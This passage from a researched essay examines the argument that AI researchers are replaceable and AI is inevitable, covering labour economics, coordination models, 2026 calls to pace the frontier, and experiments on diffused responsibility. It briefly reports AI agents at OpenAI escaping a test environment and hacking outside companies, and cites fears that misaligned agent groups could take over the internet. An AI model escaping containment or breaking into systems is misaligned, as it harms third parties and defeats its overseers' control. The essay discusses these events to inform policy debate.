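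Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, uses the same fraction and calls that last case "threshold hiring". He thought the trading firm Jane Street worked this way, expanding as fast as it could find suitable people. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the threshold would move. If people leave a whole industry, the work they leave behind becomes more profitable, so even firms with no hiring quota lower their standards a little and hire someone they would previously have rejected.

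*What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a labour market does respond to one person, on average. Usually no firm will notice one more or one fewer applicant, but occasionally that applicant will lead a firm to change its plans. If a thousand people together change how many jobs there are, each of them accounts for a thousandth of that change in expectation.

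The post also gives rough estimates of how many jobs one more applicant adds in different kinds of work. The figure is almost zero where a regulator fixes the number of places, as with medical training in Britain. It is probably below a half in banking, where people can easily move to and from other industries, and may be close to one for highly specialised jobs. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, guessed in a reply to Kuhn that it was usually between 0.2 and 0.8. These are informed guesses, because economists rarely have good estimates of both elasticities for a particular occupation.

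Capabilities research has features of both ends of the range, because software engineers can move into it from other companies but few people have trained a very large model. In the first months after a resignation, hardly anyone can acquire the missing skills, so s is low and most of the work may be lost. Over several years, high salaries attract students, and s rises.

The answer also depends on whether we look at a lab or the whole field. Suppose Ines leaves her lab, and the lab hires Tom from a competitor within a month. The competitor then has a vacancy, which it may fill from a third lab. The field has replaced Ines only when someone enters it who would otherwise have stayed out. So "They'd fill my seat in a month" can be true even when the field's net loss rate is high.

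When a researcher leaves a lab, colleagues can use the freed chips to run the next experiments on their own lists. If chips are scarcer than ideas, the lab loses only the difference in value between the departing researcher's experiments and the ones that replace them. A year-long vacancy may then slow the lab down less than expected.

### The replacement's skill and previous job

The net loss rate treats all workers as equally good. If a replacement does only a fraction r of what the original person would have done, and the net loss rate is L, the work that the original person adds is

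1 − (1 − L)r

If L is 0.25 and r is 0.8, others restore 0.75 × 0.8, or 60% of the work, and the original person adds the remaining 40%. If the replacement is equally good, the original person adds 25%. If the replacement is 40% better, the original person's contribution is slightly below zero, and a researcher who left hoping to slow AI down would speed it up a little. The replacement may also be less careful, which affects how much harm the work does as well as how fast it goes.

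The philosopher William MacAskill, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made this comparison well known. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she declined the job, somebody slightly less effective would take it and save nine. By taking the job, Sophie would save only one more life a week, and she might do more good by earning a high salary elsewhere and giving much of it away.

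MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harmful work. If Sophie became an engineer at a petrochemical company, her work would contribute to climate change. But such jobs are competitive, so someone else would take the job if she didn't, and probably wouldn't emit any less. He concluded that the company's harm was no reason for her to avoid the job if she would donate her earnings, since nobody would be worse off.

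That conclusion relies on nearly complete replacement. Earlier in the same paper, MacAskill guesses that half the benefit of a typical charity job would happen anyway, and calls this conservative. It is conservative there because less replacement weakens his case for earning money to donate. If half the harm of a petrochemical job would also happen anyway, the other half happens only because the engineer takes the job, and the donations have to outweigh it. MacAskill says in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than in his example, but that this doesn't affect the basic philosophical point. It can still affect whether someone should take a particular job.

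*Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd's 2012 master's thesis, examines one complication, which he called the "Iteration Effect". The replacement gives up another job, somebody else may fill that one, and so on along a chain. In AI, the effect of a resignation depends largely on what the replacement would otherwise have done. If they would have worked at a bank, capabilities research gains a person from banking. If they would have worked on making AI models safer, the resignation also reduces the amount of safety research.

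In July 2015, 80,000 Hours published a correction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, which lists the reasons why replacement is often incomplete: an employer may find nobody suitable, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the person who would have taken the job does something else instead. Todd, who wrote it, added that if half of the harm remains after replacement, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm".

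The correction included an apology. Todd had told Kuhn that 80,000 Hours had never claimed that a replaceable worker in a harmful career has no net effect. In 2015 he acknowledged that the organisation had sometimes suggested in its early days that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. 80,000 Hours still thought people should compare their work with what would happen without them, and it now advised them to investigate the particular job, for example by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

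### A delay of 53 minutes

We can use the net loss rate to estimate how long one missing researcher would delay AI. The inputs below are invented, so the result only illustrates the method.

Suppose the field has 5,000 equally productive researchers, and its rate of progress is proportional to the square root of their number. The square root allows for people duplicating one another's work and competing for the same chips. If one of them is absent for a year and nobody replaces them, progress during that year falls to

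√(4,999/5,000) ≈ 0.9999

of what it would have been. The field loses about one ten-thousandth of a year's progress. A year has 8,760 hours, so it needs about 0.876 hours, or 53 minutes, to make up the loss. If others replace three-quarters of the missing work, the delay falls to about 13 minutes.

The delay depends heavily on the size of the field. With a hundred researchers, which is roughly what Hinton remembers, one person's absence for a year would delay progress by nearly two days, and a ten-year absence would delay it by more than his "week or two". The square-root assumption matters less. If progress were simply proportional to the number of researchers, the delay in the field of 5,000 would be 105 minutes, before accounting for any replacement.

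We also can't add up these delays to measure the researchers' combined contribution, because each delay is calculated on the assumption that everyone else keeps working. Five thousand delays of 53 minutes come to about six months, but if all 5,000 researchers stayed away for the year, the field would lose the whole year.

The assumption that researchers are equally productive matters most. Suppose instead that the next generation of models depends on a kind of chip programming that only twenty people can do, that nobody else can learn it within a year, and that the rest of the field has to wait for those twenty. If one of them is absent for a year, and progress again scales with the square root of the number of people, this work slows by about 2.5%, which delays the field by about nine days. That is roughly a thousand times the 13-minute delay from an ordinary researcher's absence after partial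 replacement. If the field has to wait for the specialists only a tenth of the time, the delay is about 22 hours.

Few researchers stay hard to replace for long, because labs train more people or find ways around the problem. But if a specialist's employer pays several times the usual salary to keep them, and recruiters keep calling, that is some evidence that they are hard to replace. Employers don't normally pay that much when an equally good candidate is available for less.

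### "Will" and "might"

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, teaches students how to answer an employer who uses the replacement excuse to get them to do something they object to. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) suggests replacing "someone else will" with "someone else might". He points out that the employer's claim is logically equivalent to saying that the student will do the work if everybody else refuses. Both versions assume that somebody will do it, and the student is entitled to question that assumption.

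Chiodo also gives practical reasons why someone else might not do the work. Few people have advanced mathematical training, and taking over a complicated project is hard, especially if the old team has left and nobody documented the code. A replacement may be slow to find or less capable. Some work is also useful only for a limited time. If an organisation wants to exploit a security flaw before somebody fixes it, a delay of a few weeks can have the same effect as everyone refusing.

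The shortage of mathematicians is a weaker reason to think ordinary capabilities researchers are hard to replace, since so many people now work on AI and more want to. The difficulty of handing over a project is a better reason, particularly in the middle of a large training run. Even if there is a 90% chance that somebody else would do the same work in time, the person who does it still accounts for a tenth of it in expectation.

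### When the substitute is an AI model

Until recently, "someone else" meant another person, but it can now also mean an AI model. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

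A lab can run another copy of a model much faster than it can recruit and train a person, which raises the supply elasticity, s. If s rises from 1.5 to 9.5 while d stays at 0.5, the net loss rate falls from a quarter to a twentieth. A model can also read a whole codebase quickly, so handing over a project becomes easier than Chiodo assumes. Computing power limits this substitution, since a chip running a substitute researcher can't also run that researcher's experiments.

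But Anthropic's percentages don't measure how much work would continue if a person left. Claude may write nearly all of an engineer's code and still depend on the engineer to decide what to build and to notice when the code is wrong. If the engineer left, Claude's share of the work could stop too.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI models do as much research as 15,000 people, so that with the 5,000 human researchers the field has the equivalent of 20,000. If one person is absent for a year and the models carry on without them, the delay before any replacement is about 13 minutes, a quarter of what it was. But if each person directs an equal share of the models, and that share goes unused when they leave, the field loses the equivalent of four researchers and the delay is back to 53 minutes.

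The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests models are taking over some of the directing too. If that continues, capabilities researchers who say the work would go on without them will more often be right. They will also have helped make it true, because capabilities research produces the models that can replace them.

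## Is the technology coming whatever anyone does?

A lab that replaces a researcher, whether with another person or an AI model, has decided that the work should continue. The replaceability claim assumes that decision. The inevitability claim is much stronger, because it implies that no decision by anyone, alone or jointly, would keep the technology from arriving.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

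Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable could mean any of these:

- It will arrive at some time.
- It will arrive at about the time people now expect.
- It will arrive in the form it is now taking.
- It will arrive with about as much care as developers now take.

There is good evidence that human-level AI will arrive eventually. Human brains show that physics allows human-level intelligence, and the rewards for building it are so large that somebody will probably keep trying. But this evidence fits arrival in 2090 just as well as arrival in 2028.

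We also can't infer much from it about what form the technology will take or how carefully people will build it. Developers choose whether to let anyone download a model and whether to let it act on the internet unsupervised. Two companies can train equally capable models, but only one might test its model for dangerous behaviour before release.

A researcher who wants to excuse a harm has to show that the harm was coming anyway, not just the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for safety research. If he is right, the harm depends partly on when the technology arrives.

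People who seem to disagree about whether AI is inevitable may mean different things by it. In January 2026 Amodei called the period ahead a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He argued that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation changes what makes money. That is a reason to doubt that the form of AI and the care taken in building it are fixed, and Amodei doubts this too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that when many developers can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously.

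### The idle argument

The Roman writer Cicero discussed a similar piece of reasoning in *On Fate*, in 44 BC. Philosophers call it the idle argument. A sick man reasons as follows:

1. If I am fated to recover, I will recover whether or not I call a doctor.
2. If I am fated not to recover, I will not recover whether or not I call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

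Cicero remarked that anyone who followed this argument would do nothing in life. He also reported a reply by Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC who believed that fate determines everything. Chrysippus argued that fate can include the means as well as the outcome. It may be fated that Laius will have a son, but not that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Likewise, the man may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. The first premise is then false, because "I will recover" doesn't imply "I would recover whatever I did".

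A forecaster who expects advanced AI by 2030 normally assumes that companies will keep hiring researchers, buying chips and training larger models. The forecast may be right, but partly because people will do those things. It doesn't cover what would happen if they all did something else, so people are wrong to treat even a confident forecast as evidence that nobody can prevent advanced AI.

Chrysippus's reply doesn't show that the outcome depends on any particular person. If ten equally good doctors are waiting outside, the sick man needs one of them to come in, but it doesn't have to be Dr Smith. A capabilities researcher may be in Dr Smith's position, so the reply doesn't rule out that any one researcher is replaceable. But the claim that the technology is inevitable is about all the researchers together. It is like claiming that the man will recover even if none of the ten doctors comes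 in.

### When everybody's "someone else" has the same excuse

Suppose the heads of five labs each say they would stop if they could, but the other four would carry on. Each may be right about the other four. But each is pointing to people who give the same excuse, so their statements give no reason to think that anyone would carry on if the rest stopped. To show that AI is inevitable, one of them would have to point to a developer who would continue for some other reason.

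Many people in the industry describe their situation roughly this way. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of AI companies, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would rather both stop than both continue. An agreement to stop then needs enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it.

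But someone who honestly says "we would slow down if the others did" is in what game theorists call an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. They would prefer to stop once enough others have stopped, and mainly need to know that the others will.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a simple model to explain why similar crowds can behave very differently, and the model also works for labs. Suppose only five labs can build advanced AI. Each has a threshold, the number of other labs that must stop before its managers will stop.

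Let the thresholds be 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. No lab has a threshold of 0, so none stops. Now suppose that one of the labs with a threshold of 1 stops anyway. The other four then stop in turn. One stop is enough for the other lab with a threshold of 1. Two labs have now stopped, which is enough for the lab with a threshold of 2. The labs with thresholds of 3 and 4 then follow for the same reason.

Now let the thresholds be 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If one lab stops alone, nobody follows, and it only falls behind. If two labs with a threshold of 2 stop together, the third lab with that threshold follows, and then the last two do.

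For comparison, suppose every lab has a threshold of 5. Each lab has only four others to count, so none will ever stop on its own. All five could choose to stop together, but each would go back to work as soon as it was free to, so no voluntary agreement would hold.

| Thresholds | Nobody goes first | One lab stops alone | Two labs stop together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | All five continue | All five stop | All five stop |
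| 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 | All five continue | The other four continue | All five stop |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | All five continue | The other four continue | The other three continue |

As long as no lab has stopped, an observer sees five labs training models as fast as they can in all three cases. The technology is inevitable for practical purposes only in the last case, so we can't tell from this behavior whether the inevitability claim is true.

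The case that worries people most may be a mixed one, such as 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. If one lab stops, three more follow, but the fifth never stops. Advanced AI still arrives eventually. With one lab working on it instead of five, it probably arrives later, and how carefully it is built depends on which lab is left.

Real thresholds are harder to determine. Managers may not know their own, and they risk nothing by announcing that they would stop if everyone else did. Thresholds can also change. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI would not have paused in June, but after the breach it did so without waiting for any rival.

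### Technologies that people held back

In the model, a joint stop is possible in principle, and history can help us judge how often people manage one. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace collected examples of valuable technologies that people have left undeveloped or developed very slowly, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. She was responding to the many people who feared AI but dismissed slowing it down as futile or extreme. In another of her examples, American regulators kept vaccines against group A streptococcus out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year.

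In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions, after which most of the work resumed. By 1982 patients were receiving insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria. The technology arrived after only a short delay, but scientists worked under stricter safety rules than they would otherwise have had.

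Human cloning is better evidence against inevitability. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Grace points out that, without any explicit deal, countries have also mostly avoided making genetic changes that children would inherit, even though a country might gain an advantage from them. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and other countries didn't rush to catch up, which suggests that a norm can survive one person breaking it.

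The history of biological weapons shows that a country can secretly break an agreement to stop. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and it and the Soviet Union then signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. In terms of the model, the United States' threshold had apparently been met, even though the Soviet Union was only pretending to stop.

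Physicists also failed to hold back nuclear fission. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results secret so that Germany couldn't use them to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published that April, and within days German physicists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives. One group's refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's effort, because nobody can make a published result secret again.

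The United States built the atomic bomb out of fear that Germany would build one first. But in 1942, the year the Manhattan Project began, the German army concluded that it could not get a bomb in time to affect the war and gave up its leading role in the research, so the Americans were racing a competitor that had largely dropped out. The Soviet Union did build a bomb, in 1949, with the help of spies inside the American project. People who build something because they expect others to build it anyway can end up helping others do so.

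Some critics of slowing AI accept that it is possible but think it would go badly. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022), written days after Grace's post, Matthew Barnett warned that people who oppose AI for other reasons would probably push for the wrong regulations, which might be hard to undo. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would push research into countries with weaker safety standards, and that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended because chips would have kept improving. These objections can help justify continuing, but they are about the effects of slowing down, so they don't support the claim that slowing down is impossible.

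AI developers have their own record of failed restraint. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. No leading lab paused. Amodei defends that outcome in his September essay, arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

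### Why AI may be harder to hold back

Investors see far greater rewards in AI than anyone has offered cloners. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Karpf notes that Anthropic boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. A government that stopped AI would be giving up possible medical advances, military power and a large part of its citizens' savings. Even if most governments were willing to stop, one that refused would gain more from carrying on alone.

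Costs are also falling quickly. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and chip prices stay the same, then training that costs $1 billion today will cost about $28 million in two years and about $770,000 in four. Only a handful of companies can afford $1 billion, but thousands can afford $770,000, and a stop would have to include all of them. Some will probably have a threshold that nobody can meet.

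Many capable developers already exist, and some of them release models that anyone can download and modify. Axios reports that some American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, where downloadable models are closing the gap. President Trump has similarly warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*.

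These facts make a strong case that advanced AI will arrive eventually, and a fairly strong case that it is hard to delay for decades. But they don't show that the date is fixed. The sixfold annual fall in cost comes from better methods, which capabilities researchers produce. If most of them stopped, costs would fall more slowly, because only cheaper hardware would still lower them. So when people cite falling costs as a reason to keep doing capabilities research, they are citing something that research partly causes.

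The case for inevitability is also stronger for models that already exist than for ones nobody has built. Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. To build the next, more capable model, somebody still has to pay for many specialised chips and the electricity to run them. A large data centre is much easier to find than a secret biology laboratory, although inspectors would still need some way to tell what its chips were doing.

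### Attempts in 2026 to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

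The signers accepted that competitors would probably carry on if one company slowed down, which is the basis of the excuse, but they treated this as something governments could change and were trying to change it. A signer can still tell colleagues that the work will continue for now, but can't consistently say that it will continue whatever anyone does.

John Schulman, a signer and the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the letter helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. This matters when the thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4, because two labs may both be willing to stop together and still carry on if neither knows that the other is willing.

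Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the signers wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. He thinks this won them many more signatures. Even so, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to a count he reproduces that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. One signer, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder.

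Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the wording was too soft. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed on the substance but thought many fewer people would have signed if the word "stop" had been included. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees have influence over their own managers, as OpenAI's staff showed when they got Altman reinstated, but much less over the American government.

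On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI break-in had shown how a group of badly aligned agents could behave. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

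He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would be most useful against the kind of cheating that the Soviet Union got away with, because they could check whether a company had slowed down.

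*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. On 29 September, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The leaders' public support is weak evidence that a joint slowdown could hold, because they give up so little by voicing it.

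In *Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei set out principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help develop its successors. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary 14-day wait. According to VandeHei and Allen, it had also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

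David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He said big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the makers of many small models can't. Karpf had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. These objections are good reasons to check who benefits from a particular rule, but they don't show that a slowdown is impossible.

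Other critics thought the delay would be far too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Both fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would take a wait of about 174 days, and it would probably take longer, since the 60-day wait produced less delay per day than the 14-day one.

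In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, and they are not an independent check, because Lifland wrote for the AI Futures Project and used its modelling. But if they are even roughly right, a rule that applied to every lab could delay full automation by months, and a longer wait could delay it further.

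Lifland wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Research would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible. Häggström also called for a stop in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compared the labs to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thought Anthropic's offer amounted to slowing to 85.

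Amodei argues in *Part 2* that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons mostly support the second claim. He says that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they can't. His case for continuing therefore depends much more on whether AI can be safe than on whether it is inevitable.

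He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", although it helps Anthropic persuade rivals to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a company racing to superintelligence leads others to race too, and that the safety practices they copy are still woefully inadequate. If he is right about the racing, Anthropic is speeding up some of the competitors that its researchers cite as the reason they can't stop.

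## What the excuse does to people's behaviour

Someone who expects rivals to carry on has less reason to stop, even if the expectation turns out to be wrong. Economists have tested how much this matters by offering people small sums, often €10, to do something harmful, and randomly varying whether the harm would happen without them. Because the variation is random, they can tell whether the excuse changes what people do. Asking people at frontier labs why they stay can't show this, because they may have decided first and found the excuse afterwards.

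The excuse could work in two ways. A person may believe their act is harmless, because the same thing would happen without them. Or they may accept they are helping to cause harm, but feel less responsible because other people are involved. A firing squad makes both easier. The prisoner will die even if one member doesn't shoot, and one of the guns often holds a blank, so each member can hope they fired the blank.

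Someone who thinks their act is harmless because another person would do it anyway should reconsider if they learn that nobody would replace them, but someone who just feels less responsible because others are involved may carry on.

### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, €10 to have mice killed. In one condition, each person decided alone about one healthy young mouse, which would be gassed if they took the money and would live for about two years in a comfortable cage if they refused. They had all watched a video of mice being gassed. In this condition, 46.0% took the money.

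In the other condition, each group of eight people had eight mice, and everyone decided at the same time. Each person who agreed to the killing got €10, and if even one person agreed, all eight mice died. This time 58.6% took the money. If deciding in a group had no effect, a gap that large would come up by chance about one time in 25.

Every mouse in the group condition died, mostly because the mice survived only if all eight people in a group refused. When people decided alone, 54% refused. At that rate, the chance that all eight would refuse is 0.54^8, or 0.7%, so nearly every group would have lost its mice even if nobody had behaved any worse. The share of people who refused was 13 percentage points lower in groups.

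Falk and colleagues explain that change with a simple model. Let c be how much a person minds the deaths of the mice, measured in multiples of what €10 is worth to them. Let p be the chance that they are decisive (economists say "pivotal"), meaning that all seven others refuse. Taking the money brings a certain gain of 1 and an expected harm of p × c, so somebody who cares only about consequences takes it if

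c ≤ 1/p

A person deciding alone is certain to be decisive, so p is 1, and they take the money only if they mind the deaths no more than losing €10. If they are in a group with seven strangers and expect each of them to refuse with a probability of 54%, p is 0.54^7, or 1.3%, and they take the money unless they mind the deaths about 75 times as much as losing €10. If they expect each stranger to refuse with a probability of 90%, p is 48%, and they take the money unless they mind the deaths about twice as much as losing €10. A person with the same feelings about mice can therefore take the money or refuse it, depending on what they expect the others to do.

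These expectations can also be self-fulfilling. When people take the money because they think others probably will, they make it more likely that someone does. Falk and colleagues estimate that if people had enough practice to learn the real odds, almost everyone who cares only about consequences would end up taking the money.

About half the participants put the chance that all seven others had refused at more than 10%, while the choices people actually made imply about 0.2%. Participants who thought they were more likely to be decisive took the money less often. But even among those who thought they had no chance of saving the mice, 17.9% refused the €10. Falk and colleagues estimate that around one person in seven refuses whatever the others do.

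The comparison probably understates the effect of the group, because people in groups were deciding whether eight mice would die rather than one. The model implies that only 8.9% would have had eight mice killed for €10 if deciding alone. That estimate depends on assumptions about how moral feelings vary between people, so it is much less reliable than the 46.0% and 58.6%.

### Deciding in turn

Falk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 481 people and a charity for children with cancer. A person deciding alone could keep €10 or have €15 donated. In a group of eight, the charity would get €120 only if nobody kept the €10. Some groups decided all at once, while in others people decided in turn, knowing what earlier members had chosen. The experimenters then gave all the groups, and 79 of the 121 people deciding alone, a surprise second round. Before it began, the groups learned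 whether anyone had kept the €10 in the first round.

| Condition | Kept the money, round 1 | Kept the money, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | almost unchanged |
| In a group, all at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In a group, one after another | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| First person in such a group | 43.3% | 76.7% |

The groups whose members decided in turn give the clearest evidence of how people behave when they believe their choice is harmless. In the first round, about 32% of people kept the money while the donation was still intact. Once an earlier member had destroyed the donation, keeping the money cost the charity nothing, and about 95% kept it.

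The people who went first are more puzzling, because in the first round they kept the money about as often as people deciding alone, even though seven others would choose after them. On average, they thought they had a 31% chance of being decisive, but the donation survived in only two of the 17 groups whose first member gave up the money. Falk and colleagues suggest that they hoped to set an example, or didn't want to be the person who visibly destroyed the donation. If the second explanation is right, they gave up the money because they felt responsible, even though the donation would probably be lost anyway. By the second round, most of them had learned that giving up the money had achieved nothing, and three-quarters kept it.

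People who wanted the €10 don't seem to have talked themselves into believing that others would take it, at least in the experiment by Falk and colleagues. The researchers asked 87 people with no stake in the outcome to estimate how likely others were to take the money, and their estimates were close to those of the participants.

### A market in which anyone can take your place

Economists disagree about whether markets make people behave worse. In 2013 Falk and Szech reported that 45.9% of people would have a mouse killed for €10 when deciding alone, and 75.9% when trading in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the difference but traced it to repetition, because the traders had made their decision many times and the people deciding alone had made it only once.

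In those markets each person could trade only one unit, so someone who held back usually did reduce the total. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) studied what happens when holding back doesn't reduce the total. Its markets had five buyers and five sellers. Each trade earned the traders money and cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The people who decided alone made as many decisions as the traders, which deals with the objection about repetition.

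In one market, a trader could exchange only one unit per period. In a second, scaled up to match, the limit was three. In the third, any trader could serve the entire market, so someone else could make any trade that one person declined. People behaved somewhat worse in the two limited markets than they did alone. In the unlimited one, they traded about as much as economists would expect from people who didn't care about the vaccines at all.

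That result alone doesn't show that anyone used the replacement excuse. When trade has no limits, one unscrupulous buyer and one unscrupulous seller can make every trade while the other eight abstain. Ziegler and colleagues call this market selection, and it would make the total look just as bad without anyone's behaviour getting worse.

The researchers distinguished between the two explanations in three ways. In the unlimited market, 83% of people tried to make trades that earned almost nothing and still cancelled a donation, compared with 16% and 32% in the two limited markets, so a few unscrupulous traders weren't responsible. The researchers also formed groups of people who all cared moderately about the donations, and told them so, but trade was just as heavy. Finally, they showed some traders selected information from earlier sessions that made others seem more active. Those traders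 became more active themselves, which is good evidence that beliefs about being replaced cause the behaviour rather than just correlate with it.

An AI researcher who says the least careful lab will do the work anyway is describing market selection. But in this experiment, people who had scruples and set them aside did most of the work.

Those people still thought the trades were wrong. Of 1,022 participants, 841 had rated taking €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF as socially inappropriate. Participants rated trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, including the one where they traded without restraint. This fits with people feeling excused, though they could also have believed that others frowned on trading and that their own trades would make no difference.

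In an earlier version of the study, *Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020), Ziegler and colleagues also asked traders afterwards how much the typical participant cared about the donations. Traders in the markets with many units guessed far too low. They had watched others trade and apparently concluded that the others didn't care, though many of the others were probably trading for the same reason they were. Researchers at a frontier lab could easily make this mistake about colleagues who keep coming to work.

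### Hearing the excuse

In all these experiments, the replacement was real. Danzer and Holzmann tested what happens if people only hear the excuse in *Excuse My Behavior* (2025). The final analysis, in Holzmann's dissertation, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (2026), covers 2,408 people chosen to represent the adult population of Germany.

Each person made three choices between a cheaper product and one that caused less carbon dioxide: an ordinary or an organic cotton shirt, apples from New Zealand or Germany, and a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. The products were imaginary, but for a fifth of the participants, the experimenters gave one of the choices real consequences. Someone who had picked the flight received the €25 difference in price, and someone who had picked the train triggered a donation that cut emissions by 156 kg.

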